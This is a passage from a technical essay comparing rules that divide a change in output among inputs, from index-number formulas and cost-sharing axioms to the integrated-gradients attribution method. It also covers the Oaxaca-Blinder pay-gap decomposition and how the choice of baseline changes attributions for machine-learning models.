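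Montgomery's rule reappeared in 1998, when Ang, Zhang and Choi presented it as a refined version of Divisia's method. Energy researchers now call it additive LMDI-I, short for logarithmic mean Divisia index. The name can be misleading because the rule uses only the two end points, not the path that prices and quantities took between them.

A variant called additive LMDI-II, or the additive Sato-Vartia rule, weights the goods differently, but with a single good it gives the same result as Montgomery's rule. On the Dutch data, Montgomery's rule gave results very close to the average over all orders.

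### How the rules do on standard tests

Economists have long compared index formulas by testing whether they have certain desirable properties. Four of these matter most for differences, besides completeness:

- **Time reversal:** swapping the two dates only changes the signs of the effects.
- **Monotonicity:** a higher final price never lowers the price effect.
- **Consistency in aggregation:** computing the effects for groups of goods and then combining the groups gives the same result as computing them all at once.
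- **Sign changes:** the rule still works if a factor goes from negative to positive or the reverse.

The table gives the results for the rules that divide differences. Those for the last three rules are from de Boer and Rodrigues.

| Rule | Price and quantity effects in the example | Complete | Time reversal | Monotonicity | Consistency in aggregation | Sign changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
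| Laspeyres | 1 and 2 | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Paasche | 3 and 4 | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Bennet | 2 and 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Montgomery (LMDI-I) | 1.93 and 3.07 | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Additive Sato-Vartia (LMDI-II) | 1.93 and 3.07 | yes | yes | no | no | no |

Laspeyres' price effect fails time reversal. Going from (1, 1) to (2, 3), the effect is 1, but going back it is −3, because the starting quantity is now 3.

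Montgomery's failure of monotonicity is less obvious. If a good's quantity rises from 1 to 100 while its price falls from 1 to 0.3, the price effect is about −10.3. If the price falls to 0.1 instead, the price effect is −9, so the larger price cut appears to reduce spending by less. This can happen only when a price falls by more than 63%. Balk considers the problem unlikely to matter in practice, which seems reasonable for ordinary prices.

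Each of the following indexes fails at least one of the corresponding tests for ratios. Fisher's index passes monotonicity but isn't consistent in aggregation. The ratio form of Montgomery's rule is consistent in aggregation, but if all prices rise by the same factor, the resulting price index doesn't always equal that factor. The Sato-Vartia index always equals that factor, but it fails monotonicity and isn't consistent in aggregation.

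Bennet's rule passes every test in the table, but de Boer and Rodrigues recommend Montgomery's when no factor changes sign, because it is easier to program. This advantage is smaller than it looks, because the straight-line integral gives the same shares as Bennet's rule for any product of distinct factors, without going through the 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations that Bennet's rule requires for each of n factors.

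#### Zeros and changes of sign

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the log-mean rule needs a workaround when a factor starts or ends at zero. De Boer and Rodrigues replace zeros with a very small positive number, 10⁻¹⁴ in their program, and so regard the rule as robust to zeros. The replacement always produces an answer, but the answer can depend heavily on the number chosen.

Suppose x goes from 0 to 2 and y goes from 1 to 3, so xy rises by 6. The straight-line rule gives 4 to x and 2 to y. The log-mean rule gives 5.81 to x and 0.19 to y if the zero is replaced with 10⁻¹⁴, and 5.24 and 0.76 if it is replaced with 0.001. As the replacement shrinks towards zero, x's share approaches the whole 6, although y tripled.

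If both inputs start at zero, even the limit is arbitrary. Replacing both zeros with 10⁻¹⁴ gives x and y about 3 each. Replacing x's zero with 10⁻¹⁴ and y's with 10⁻²⁸ gives them about 2 and 4. These replacements are all too small to affect the output noticeably, but changing y's moves a sixth of the total from x to y.

A change of sign causes worse trouble, because a quantity that grows or shrinks at a constant percentage rate never crosses zero. No such path leads from −1 to 2, and the logarithm of their ratio doesn't exist. Bennet's rule still works. If x goes from −1 to 2 and y from 1 to 3, their product rises by 7, and the rule assigns 6 to x and 1 to y.

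Negative numbers occur in economic tables. In the Dutch emissions data that de Boer and Rodrigues analysed, the category for changes in stocks can be positive in one year and negative in the next. To use logarithms, they first had to spread the stock changes over other categories. A more general workaround exists, but it requires treating every sign change separately, and they advise against it.

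### From economies to networks

These difficulties are common in networks, so Bennet's path is usable for most of them and Montgomery's isn't. A black baseline image sets every pixel to zero in the usual encoding, so the log-mean rule would depend on the numbers that replaced the zeros. Activations, the numbers a network computes internally, are often negative and can change sign between the baseline and the input. Unlike the straight-line shares, the log-mean shares also change when a scale's zero point moves, even if the baseline moves with it. Logarithms could still suit a model whose inputs are all positive and grow by percentages, such as prices or incomes.

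A more basic problem with applying Divisia's approach to a photograph is that the change from a black image to the photograph never happened, so there are no intermediate observations to find. An economist who doubts the assumed path between two annual figures can look for monthly or weekly figures to replace parts of it. Running the network on a half-darkened photograph shows how the network responds to that image, but not whether the path should pass through it.

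Hulten's conditions don't solve the problem either. They work because buyers adjust their purchases to prices, which ties the quantities to the prices all along the path. A network's inputs can also be related to each other, but those relations don't necessarily make each input's effect depend only on the end points.

Some models receive inputs with a history. If a hospital's model estimates the same patient's risk of Alzheimer's disease every year, the successive profiles form a path, and Divisia's method can divide the rise in estimated risk along it. This shows how much each entry in the profile contributed as the patient aged. It can't answer the original question of why this patient's estimate is higher than a standard patient's, because there is no history of one patient's profile changing into the other's.

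## Axioms that single out one rule

Tests such as time reversal compare existing rules. Cost-sharing theorists instead start with requirements, called axioms, and prove which rules satisfy all of them. If only one rule does, anyone who accepts the axioms has to accept that rule.

### Sharing a joint cost

Suppose several towns build a reservoir together, and its cost depends on how much water each town demands. The reservoir costs nothing if no town demands water, and its cost never falls when a town demands more. A cost-sharing rule divides the cost into a bill for each town, and no bill can be negative. The towns' demands are the inputs, the cost is the output, and the baseline is zero demand from every town.

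Completeness requires the bills to add up to the cost. Additivity requires that when a cost has separate parts, such as digging and pipes, each town's bill equal the sum of what it would pay for each part alone. The Dummy axiom requires that a town pay nothing if its demand never affects the cost.

Some familiar rules fail at least one of these requirements. Billing in proportion to the water demanded is complete and additive, but it charges a town for pipes even if its demand doesn't affect their cost. Billing in proportion to what each town would have paid on its own satisfies Dummy but isn't additive.

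Eric Friedman proved in 2004 that if the cost function is smooth, the rules that satisfy all three axioms are exactly the averages of path rules in which no demand reverses direction along the path. An average can include anywhere from one path to infinitely many, and its weights can depend on the demands but not on the cost function.

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that a town's bill can depend only on how the cost responds to that town's own demand. If two cost functions have the same partial derivative with respect to town A's demand, their difference doesn't depend on A's demand. A therefore pays nothing towards the difference, so its bill is the same under both functions.

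Bills can't be negative, so A's bill is a weighted sum of that derivative over the possible levels of demand, with no negative weights. Completeness makes the towns' weights behave like a flow that starts at zero demand, never runs backwards and arrives in full at the actual demands. This flow can be divided into streams, each following a path from zero demand to the actual demands.

Friedman's theorem still leaves a wide choice. In the running example, x can get any share from 1 to 3.

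### Five axioms for sums of products

A change between two dates isn't quite a cost-sharing problem, because it doesn't start from zero. One could divide the initial and final values separately, each starting from zero, and subtract the initial shares from the final ones. Sun and Sundararajan reject this approach, which can attribute part of the change to an input that stayed fixed. For example, the straight-line and averaged-order rules both split xy equally when starting from zero. If x goes from 1 to 2 while y stays at 1, subtracting the two splits gives each input half of the increase.

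They instead state axioms for the change itself. Completeness is part of their definition of an attribution, and they add five requirements:

- Additivity: the shares for a sum of functions are the sums of the shares for each function.
- Dummy: an input gets nothing if the function doesn't depend on it.
- Conditional Nonnegativity: if raising an input never lowers the output, the input doesn't get a negative share for rising or a positive share for falling.
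- Affine Scale Invariance: the shares don't change when someone changes an input's unit or zero point and rewrites the function to match.
- Anonymity: renaming the inputs doesn't affect their shares.

They prove that exactly one rule satisfies all five axioms on multilinear functions, which are sums of products where each input appears at most to the first power. The result also holds for the sum of a multilinear function and a separable one. For this larger class they use a slightly stronger version of Dummy, under which an input gets nothing if it has no effect between the start and end points, even if it matters elsewhere.

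A multilinear function's values at the corners of the box between the start and end points determine it everywhere inside. Sun and Sundararajan use this to show that, for such functions, the only rules satisfying Additivity, the stronger Dummy and Conditional Nonnegativity are averages of the one-at-a-time orders, with weights that may vary with the end points. A curved path also gives such an average. In the running example, the curve y = 1 + 2(x − 1)² gives x a share of 5/3, which is two thirds of its x-first share of 1 plus one third of its y-first share of 3.

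Affine Scale Invariance then makes the weights the same for all end points, because a change of units and zero points can turn any problem into one where every input goes from 0 to 1. Anonymity makes the weights equal for all orders, which leaves the averaged-order rule. The straight-line rule satisfies the same five axioms, so it must give the same shares on these functions.

The axioms don't single out one rule outside this class. Both rules satisfy them for every smooth function, but Sun and Sundararajan prove that the rules agree for all start and end points only if the function is multilinear plus separable. The straight line cuts each rectangle into two triangles, and the rules agree only if the cross derivative has the same integral over both. If that holds for every rectangle, the cross derivative can't vary with either of the two inputs. One squared input, as in x²y, is enough to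 make the rules disagree for some start and end points, and most neural networks are far from multilinear.

Other axioms from cost-sharing theory distinguish between the two rules. One requires that if the cost depends only on the total demand, everyone pays in proportion to their demand. Only the straight-line rule satisfies this axiom together with Additivity, Dummy and invariance to units. For example, if the demands are x = 1 and y = 2 and the cost is (x + y)³ = 27, the straight-line rule charges 9 and 18, while the averaged-order rule charges 10 and 17.

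Under another axiom, monotonicity, a party that demands more should never pay less. In 1999, Eric Friedman and Hervé Moulin used it with a few other axioms to single out the averaged-order rule. The straight-line rule can violate it. Suppose two parties demand x and y, the cost is the smaller of the two demands, and y = 3. If x = 2, x is smaller all along the line, so the first party pays the whole cost of 2. If x = 4, y is smaller all along the line, so the first party pays nothing. The averaged-order rule charges the first party 1 when x = 2 and 1.5 when x = 4.

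Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function and consider the choice between the two rules' answers somewhat subjective. That seems right, because proportionality and monotonicity are both attractive and neither rule provides both.

### The purchasing example

In Sun and Sundararajan's purchasing example, spending is a single product, e = a·p·c, so the theorem applies. The amount a rises from 4 to 5, the unit price p from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate c from 1 to 1.5, so the increase in spending to divide among the three inputs is 86.

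| Order of changes | Amount | Unit price | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| amount, price, rate | 1 | 55 | 30 |
| amount, rate, price | 1 | 82.5 | 2.5 |
| price, amount, rate | 12 | 44 | 30 |
| price, rate, amount | 18 | 44 | 24 |
| rate, amount, price | 1.5 | 82.5 | 2 |
| rate, price, amount | 18 | 66 | 2 |
| Mean | 8.6 | 62.3 | 15.1 |

The manufacturing department, which controls the amount, could therefore take the blame for anything from 1 to 18, depending on the order. The straight line gives the same figure as the mean. Along it p = 1 + 11t and c = 1 + t/2, so

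attribution to a = (5 − 4) × ∫₀¹ (1 + 11t)(1 + t/2) dt ≈ 8.6.

Listing the orders for a product of n inputs quickly becomes impractical as n grows, but Sun and Sundararajan give an algorithm whose running time grows only as n².

### Whether the zero point matters

The log-mean rule attributes about 68.6 of the 86 to the price instead of 62.3, so it must violate one of the five axioms.

For positive inputs, the rule's path of constant percentage changes never reverses direction, so the rule satisfies Additivity, Dummy and Conditional Nonnegativity, as all such path rules do. It treats all inputs alike, so it also satisfies Anonymity. Switching an input from euros to cents multiplies its coordinate of the path by 100, which doesn't affect the shares. The only condition left is invariance to the zero point.

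The log-mean rule fails that requirement. Suppose we record x in the running example on a scale whose zero is 9 units lower, so that the recorded value w goes from 10 to 11. The output is now (w − 9)y, or wy − 9y. Applying the log-mean rule to each term gives x a share of about 1.84, compared with 1.93 on the original scale. The straight-line rule gives 2 on both scales.

Whether this counts against the log-mean rule depends on the inputs. Temperature has different zeros in Celsius and Fahrenheit, and programmers may scale the same pixel from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1. An attribution that changed with such conventions would be hard to defend.

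Amounts, prices and exchange rates, by contrast, have a natural zero. Zero tonnes means no purchase, and nobody measures prices from any other zero. Sun and Sundararajan's business examples, such as quoting advertising costs per thousand or per million views, involve only a change of unit. They also mention the Reynolds number, a ratio used to describe fluid flow, as a quantity with no natural reference point, but it is zero when the fluid is at rest. There is therefore little reason to adopt the axiom that rules out the log-mean split in their own purchasing example, where the choice changes the amount of the increase attributed to the procurement department by 6.3.

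Without this requirement, invariance to units would also allow a path on which the squares of the inputs change at a constant rate, which gives x about 2.06 in the running example. Any other power would work too, so the firm would need another reason to choose logarithms.

### The claim that integrated gradients is unique

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms in 2017 because they couldn't find an experiment that distinguished flaws in an attribution method from flaws in the model or the effects of unnatural test images. They argued for integrated gradients in two steps.

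"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" first claims that only path methods satisfy completeness, Dummy, linearity and implementation invariance, citing Friedman for the proof. Linearity extends additivity to weighted sums. Implementation invariance requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same attributions, even if their internal calculations differ. The paper then claims that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Symmetry requires two inputs to get equal shares if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in both the baseline and the actual input. The paper acknowledges that the averaged-order rule also preserves symmetry, but that rule averages over many paths and takes far more computation.

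Both steps had gaps. Friedman's theorem assumes that the cost never falls as demand rises and that nobody gets a negative share. Lundstrom and colleagues pointed out that neither assumption holds for networks in general. In 2011, Sun and Sundararajan had written only that they suspected a version of the theorem would hold for attribution.

Lundstrom and colleagues give a counterexample with the function xy, a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0). Their path raises y to 1, raises x to 1, and then lowers y back to 0. This gives x a share of 1 and y a share of −1. The method satisfies all four axioms, but no average over paths without reversals can produce a negative share here.

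They leave open whether the four axioms at least guarantee an average over paths of limited length that may double back. For smooth functions, one exception adds the cross derivative at some fixed point to x's straight-line share and subtracts it from y's. The total stays the same, linearity still holds, and so does dummy, because the cross derivative is zero if the function ignores either input. But a function with tiny, rapid ripples can have small slopes and an enormous cross derivative, and no average over paths of limited length can produce enormous shares from small slopes.

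To repair the first step, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no input may get a negative share if the output never falls along any path without reversals from the baseline to the input. In the proof, they add a steep enough linear function to a smooth function to make it non-decreasing, so Friedman's theorem applies to the sum. They then subtract the linear function, whose shares are not in dispute.

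Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, found the problem with the second step. Symmetry restricts the path only when the two inputs start at equal values and end at equal values. Their counterexample is a path that is straight in that case and curved in others. In the running example, the path is x = 1 + t² and y = 1 + t + t², so the share is about 2.17 for x and 2.83 for y. This path can double back when the end values are far apart. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* gives a counterexample that never doubles back. In the running example, its path is x = 1 + t and y = 1 + 2t⁴, so the share is 1.4 for x and 3.6 for y.

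Lerma and Lucas still prefer the straight line because it is the simplest path, and they think replacing it requires a justification. They also corrected the 2017 proof of completeness, which didn't rule out some functions for which the integral fails. One example is max(x, y), whose partial derivatives don't exist anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so integrated gradients gives no answer along that line.

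### Four repairs

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) gives four sets of axioms that each single out integrated gradients. The simplest set keeps the symmetry axiom and adds Affine Scale Invariance. Under the second axiom, we can change units and zero points so that every input that changes goes from 0 to 1. These inputs then start and end equal, so symmetry requires them to move together. Reversing the change of scale turns this path into the straight line from the baseline to the input.

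This result applies only to methods that use a single path without reversals. The averaged-order rule satisfies both axioms but uses many paths. It is excluded because of its computing time, which matters in practice but doesn't affect which shares are right. Symmetry does count against some single-path alternatives, since Sarpong and Commey list guided integrated gradients and blur integrated gradients as methods that don't preserve it.

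Another characterization covers all attribution methods and relies on the cost-sharing axiom of proportional bills. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that this axiom seems more sensible for investors in a common fund than for the inputs of a network.

A third uses symmetric monotonicity, which compares inputs across functions. If one function is at least as sensitive to input i as another is to input j at every point, then i's share per unit of change must be at least as large as j's. For example, the derivative of xy² with respect to x is y², and so is the derivative of y³/3 with respect to y. For a change from (0, 0) to (1, 1), x's share of xy² must therefore equal y's share of y³/3. Since y³/3 depends only on y, y gets its whole change of 1/3. Hence x gets 1/3 of the change in xy², and y gets the other 2/3.

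These are the straight-line shares, while the averaged-order rule gives 1/2 each. The argument compares the output per unit of one input with the output per unit of another, which is natural for two pixels but less so for a price and a quantity.

#### Building up from monomials

The remaining characterization comes from *Distributing Synergy Functions*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's 2023 paper. It starts from monomials, which are products of powers of the inputs, each measured from its baseline, and requires a method to divide them in proportion to the exponents, as integrated gradients does. If x and y go from 0 to u and v in a straight line, the share of x in xᵃyᵇ is

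u × ∫₀¹ a(tu)ᵃ⁻¹(tv)ᵇ dt = a·uᵃvᵇ × ∫₀¹ tᵃ⁺ᵇ⁻¹ dt = a/(a + b) × uᵃvᵇ.

Linearity extends the rule to polynomials. In the running example, let X = x − 1 and Y = y − 1, so that xy = 1 + X + Y + XY. At the end point, X = 1 and Y = 2. The term X adds 1 to x's share, and the term Y adds 2 to y's share. The rule splits the term XY, which equals 2, equally between x and y, so x receives 2 in total and y receives 3.

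For other functions, the characterization requires continuity. A Taylor series approximates a function by polynomials of higher and higher degree, and the shares for these polynomials must approach the shares for the function itself. Consider x·eʸ going from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the output rises from 0 to e ≈ 2.72. The series is

x + xy + xy²/2 + xy³/6 + ...

Dividing each term between x and y in proportion to their exponents gives x the amounts 1, 1/2, 1/6, 1/24 and so on, which add up to e − 1 ≈ 1.72. The amounts for y are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. The integral along the straight line gives the same result.

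This argument shows clearly how integrated gradients works, but it is weak support for the method because the premise about monomials already contains most of the conclusion. Someone who thinks every input in a monomial should get an equal share can replace that premise, keep the rest, and follow the same steps to the averaged-order rule, which gives x about 1.86 and y about 0.86.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best attribution method, and they treat the more distinctive axioms as a guide to where integrated gradients is suitable.

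### Rotated coordinates

*Interpretability*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues for the straight line by adding an axiom to the four that Sundararajan and colleagues used. The activations of a network's internal layer form a vector, which we can describe with many sets of axes, and no one set need be the right one. The added axiom therefore requires that if we rotate the axes so that the activation vector lies along one of them, that axis gets all the credit and the others none. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), which describes a method for finding features that interact with few others, cites the claim that these axioms single out the straight line as its reason for using integrated gradients.

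To test the argument, take a baseline of (0, 0) and activations of (1, 1). Let u measure distance along the line between them and w the distance to one side of it. The post's proof sketch uses a function that in two dimensions amounts, apart from a constant, to

F = u·e^(−zw²),

where z is a positive number. F is high on the line and falls off to either side. Suppose a path leaves the line and returns further along. F falls on the way out, when u is small, and rises on the way back, when u is larger, so w gets more credit than blame. Integration by parts gives its share as

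∫ (1 − e^(−zw²)) du,

which is positive for every path that leaves the line without reversing x or y. If z is very large, the path that changes x first and then y gives w almost all the credit, although w is zero at both ends. Because no such path gives w a negative share, averaging over several paths can't cancel the positive ones. In more dimensions the same formula gives the combined share of all the sideways directions. The central step of the sketch is therefore sound.

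One of the argument's two gaps elsewhere is that it relies on Friedman for the claim that the original four axioms leave only averages of paths without reversals, which Lundstrom and colleagues had refuted. Adding non-decreasing positivity as an axiom fixes this.

The other gap is more serious. The axiom as worded covers only the case where the activation vector lies along an axis, and the averaged-order rule satisfies it if we reapply the rule in the new coordinates. Since w starts and ends at zero, changing the coordinates one at a time never moves w, so u gets everything. To exclude the averaged-order rule, the axiom must also require the paths to stay fixed when the axes rotate.

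That stronger requirement makes sense if the axes are arbitrary, but not if they have a meaning, as price and quantity do, or if the network applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. Apollo Research calls integrated gradients only "a decent attribution method" in the post's subtitle, and acknowledges that people disagree about which axioms are common sense.

### What the theorems take as given

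An analyst has to choose the function and its inputs before any of these theorems apply. For example, Sun and Sundararajan describe an advertiser that buys two kinds of advertisement. The price of search advertisements rises from $1 to $2 per click, while their clicks stay at 100. The price of advertisements on other websites rises from 1 cent to 2 cents per click, and their clicks rise from 100 to 10,000. Total spending rises from $101 to $400.

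If the advertiser applies the rule to each kind of click separately, higher prices account for a $150.50 increase in spending. If it first computes an overall price per click, that price falls from about 50 cents to 4 cents because most clicks are now cheap. Under the same rule, prices then account for a decrease of about $2,397. Sun and Sundararajan consider the separate calculation more meaningful, but this is a judgement about advertising, and their axioms allow both.

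The theorems also take the baseline as given, and none of the axioms determines it. Apollo Research reports no principled way to choose one for a network's internal layers. Even the natural-looking baseline of zero leaves part of the activation unexplained. A layer of sigmoid units, which squeeze any number into the range from 0 to 1, outputs 1/2 when its inputs are zero, so the shares account only for the difference from 1/2. Using average activations creates a similar problem, since a layer's average output usually differs from its output at the average input.

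The axioms also don't require a single baseline. Lundstrom and colleagues show that most of them have counterparts for a method that averages integrated gradients over many baselines. Completeness, for instance, becomes the requirement that the shares add up to the output minus the average output at the baselines. Someone who accepts every axiom can therefore compare a photograph with a black image, a blurred copy or a thousand other photographs, and get different shares each time.

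## Choosing the baseline

Changing the baseline can move the shares as much as changing the path. Take f(x, y) = xy at the input (2, 3), where x is the price of a good and y is the number of units a household buys, so the household spends 6. From a baseline (r, s), the straight-line rule gives

attribution to x = (2 − r)(3 + s)/2

attribution to y = (3 − s)(2 + r)/2.

| Baseline | Share of x | Share of y | Comparison |
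|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | a price of zero and no purchases |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | one unit at a price of 1, for example last year |
| (0, 3) | 6 | 0 | three units for free |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 6 | the same price, but no purchases |

Each row is correct for some question. If an employer used to provide three units for free and now charges 2 for each, the baseline is (0, 3) and the household's spending is due entirely to the price. If the household has just started buying the good at an unchanged price, the baseline is (2, 0) and its spending is due entirely to the quantity. The all-zero baseline, a common default in software, describes a household that buys nothing even though the good is free.

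Baselines with the same output can still lead to different divisions. Spending is zero at every baseline of the form (0, s), so the amount to divide is always 6, but x gets 3 + s and y gets 3 − s. For example, if the baseline is five free units, the price gets 8 and the quantity gets −2, because the household takes fewer units than at the baseline.

### The reference group in pay gaps

Labour economists have argued about a similar choice for half a century. In 1973 Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder published a method for dividing the pay gap between two groups, such as men and women, into a part that differences in characteristics explain and a part that they don't. A separate regression for each group estimates how much each characteristic, such as a year of work experience, adds to the logarithm of hourly pay. Let X be the average of one characteristic and b the amount that one unit of it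 adds to log pay, with the subscript 0 for women and 1 for men. The characteristic then contributes X₁b₁ − X₀b₀ to the gap, which splits into

explained part = (X₁ − X₀)b₁

unexplained part = X₀(b₁ − b₀).

The full decomposition sums these parts over all characteristics and counts the difference between the two regressions' constants as unexplained. It has the same form as the spending problem, with characteristics as quantities and b as prices.

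These formulas take men's pay structure as the reference, because they value the difference in characteristics at b₁. With women's pay structure as the reference, the explained part is (X₁ − X₀)b₀ and the unexplained part is X₁(b₁ − b₀). *Decomposition Methods in Economics* (Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo, 2010) compares several references on data for about 5,300 Americans aged 35 to 43 in 2000. The gap in average log pay was 0.233, or about 26%.

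| Reference pay structure | Explained | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Men's | 0.197 | 0.036 |
| Women's | 0.136 | 0.097 |
| Weighted mean of the two | 0.167 | 0.066 |
| One regression for everyone, with an indicator for sex | 0.142 | 0.092 |

Characteristics therefore explain 85% of the gap with men's pay structure as the reference, but only 58% with women's. Most of that difference comes from part-time work, which on average made up 13.5% of women's work experience and 4.9% of men's. In the regressions, part-time experience is associated with a much larger loss of pay for men than for women. The difference in part-time work explains 0.064 of the gap at men's rate, but only 0.017 at women's.

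The two unexplained parts also have different meanings. Women with their present characteristics would gain 0.036 under men's pay structure, while men with theirs would lose 0.097 under women's. Averaging the two results hides this difference, which arises largely because women have more part-time experience and men's pay structure penalises it more than women's does.

Fortin and colleagues describe the task as choosing a meaningful counterfactual and conclude that "there will be no right answer." They also warn against reading the unexplained part as the causal effect of discrimination, since discrimination may have influenced characteristics such as experience.

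Choosing one group's pay structure as the reference means choosing one of the two one-at-a-time orders, because both groups stay fixed as end points. In 1983 Cordelia Reimers proposed using the mean of the two groups' values of b, which gives Bennet's rule. Any other reference b* corresponds to a path that moves pay from b₀ to b*, then changes the characteristics, and then moves pay from b* to b₁. Economists want b* to represent pay without discrimination, which may match neither group's actual pay. The data contain no third group paid this way, so economists have to make an assumption about b*.

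In 1988 David Neumark suggested estimating b* from one regression on both groups together. Jann (2008), in *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models*, points out that the coefficients can then absorb part of the pay difference between the sexes. Suppose each year of education adds 0.1 to log pay, women earn 0.2 less than men at every level of education, and men have one more year on average. The gap in average log pay is then 0.3, of which education should explain 0.1. With equal numbers of men and women and a standard deviation of one year within each group, the joint regression estimates that a year of education adds 0.14, because better-educated people are more often men. It therefore attributes 0.14 of the gap to education, including 0.04 that is due to sex. Jann recommends adding an indicator for sex to the joint regression, which removes this error.

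The reference matters little when the interaction term is small. In Jann's example with Swiss data from 1998, the gap is 0.173 and the interaction term is 0.006, so education, experience and time with the employer explain either 0.085 or 0.091 of it, depending on the reference.

#### Omitted categories

Whichever reference group is chosen, the contribution of a categorical characteristic to the unexplained part of the gap depends on which category the regression omits. A regression represents industry, for example, by comparing pay in each sector with pay in one omitted sector. Fortin and colleagues use four sectors. If they omit the one that includes construction and utilities, industry contributes −0.092 to the unexplained part. If they omit education, health and public administration instead, it contributes 0.014. The constant's contribution falls from 0.128 to 0.022, so the unexplained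 total stays at 0.036. Industry's contribution to the explained part is 0.017 either way.

Jann shows that the same thing happens with any characteristic that has no natural zero. Suppose a year of schooling adds 0.02 more to men's log pay than to women's, and women average 13 years. Schooling then contributes 0.26 to the unexplained part if we count all years, but only 0.02 if we count years beyond the twelfth. Moving the zero point also changes the constant, which becomes the pay of someone with twelve years of schooling. Because the recoding mixes two inputs, the result depends on the zero point even under the averaged-order rule.

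When results depend on which category is omitted, one remedy is equivalent to omitting each category in turn and averaging the results. Jann notes that this is still somewhat arbitrary, because one could instead weight the categories by size. Fortin and colleagues prefer to omit a single category that readers understand and other studies also omit, such as high-school graduates.

### Single baselines for models

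Users of integrated gradients usually want the baseline to represent missing information, but a model needs a number for every input. Choosing all zeros assumes that zero means absence. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, defend this choice for images, arguing that both people and models understand an image through its pixel values, whose implicit reference is zero. They acknowledge that an object detector still returns boxes and class scores for a black image, and they use these as the baseline for the output. Their argument depends on how a program encodes the pixels, since on a scale from −1 to 1 an all-zero image is grey.

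For other data, zero can be far from neutral. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, but a zero baseline would give it no attribution because the input equals the baseline. For the same reason, a black baseline gives no attribution to the black parts of a killer whale in an image.

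One way round this is to start from the valid image that differs most from the photograph, but that image contains a lot of information about the photograph. Blurring the photograph removes detail in a way people find natural, but using the blurred copy as a baseline means assuming that the missing information is the fine detail. Pixels that resemble their neighbours barely change under blurring, so they tend to get little credit.

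The mean of the training data shifts with the scale when someone changes an input's zero point, but it may be an input that never occurs. For a weather model, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* suggests alternatives such as the average for the time of year or another forecast. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), which explains how models classify tissue slides, argues that the mean tends to favour the most common class. It instead compares tumour slides with patches from tumour-free slides to explain why the model found a tumour rather than healthy tissue.

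*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) found that the choice among zero, mean and blurred baselines has measurable effects for image classifiers. The axioms don't help with this choice because they take the baseline as given. A blurred baseline is different for each photograph, so the shares for two photographs divide differences measured from two different baseline outputs.

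### Averaging over a population

Expected gradients averages the shares from many baselines, usually drawn from a population such as the training data. Using the mean of those examples as the only baseline would be faster but can give different shares. For a product, the shares differ by a simple amount.

Let the input be (x, y) and the random baseline (X, Y), with means x̄ and ȳ. For each baseline, the straight-line rule gives x a share of

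½(x − X)(y + Y) = ½(xy + xY − Xy − XY).

The average of XY over the population is x̄ȳ + Cov(X, Y), where the covariance is positive if X and Y tend to be high together. Averaging the whole expression therefore gives

average share of x = ½(x − x̄)(y + ȳ) − ½Cov(X, Y).

The term before the covariance is the share from the mean baseline. The same steps give y's share, which also falls by half the covariance.

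Suppose half the population is at (0, 0) and half at (2, 2), so the mean is (1, 1) and the covariance is 1. For the input (2, 3), the baseline (0, 0) gives shares of 3 and 3, and (2, 2) gives 0 and 2. The shares average 1.5 and 2.5, whereas the mean baseline gives 2 and 3. If the two halves are at (0, 2) and (2, 0) instead, the mean is the same but the covariance is −1, and the average shares rise to 2.5 and 3.5.

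The totals differ because the average output of the population is not the output at its average member. In the first population, the average output is 2, but the output at the average member is 1. *Canonical Integrated Gradients* (Hentschel, 2026) describes this difference for models in general and calls it the Jensen gap. In Hentschel's model of house prices in Ames, Iowa, the mean log price is 12.014, but the model predicts 11.948 for a house with average features, which is a price about 6% lower. Shares measured from the mean baseline therefore don't add up to the difference between a house's predicted log price and the mean log price.

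If the baseline is random noise drawn independently for each pixel, the covariance is zero, so for a product, averaging the shares over many noise images gives the same result as using their mean as the baseline. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are strongly correlated, so averaging over photographs can give a different result even if each pixel has the same mean and spread as in the noise.

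Averaging attributions over many baselines keeps linearity and Dummy, and makes it unlikely that a pixel gets no credit merely because it matches the baseline. But it requires choosing a population to draw the baselines from, and *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* asks whether this has "simply postponed the problem" of choosing a baseline.

### Neutral predictions

Hentschel proposes choosing the baseline based on the model's output. In this view, an explanation should account for the difference between the model's prediction and the one it would make with no information about the case. This neutral prediction is the mean outcome for a regression and the frequency of each class for a classifier.

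Many inputs usually share the neutral prediction. If the neutral prediction for the product xy is 2, then (1, 2) and (2, 1) are both neutral baselines. At the input (2, 3), where the product is 6, both leave 4 to divide, but (1, 2) gives x and y shares of 2.5 and 1.5, while (2, 1) gives them 0 and 4. Hentschel therefore averages the shares over baselines taken from real examples whose predictions are close to neutral. The closest examples get the most weight, and the weights are adjusted so that the average baseline prediction is exactly neutral. The averaged shares then add up to the prediction minus the neutral prediction.

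For the houses, the average importance of the features under this method correlated at 0.996 with their importance under expected gradients. Individual explanations agreed less, and the choice of baseline changed which feature ranked first for 17% to 20% of houses. This method needed about a twelfth of the computing time because it used 123 baselines instead of 1,000.

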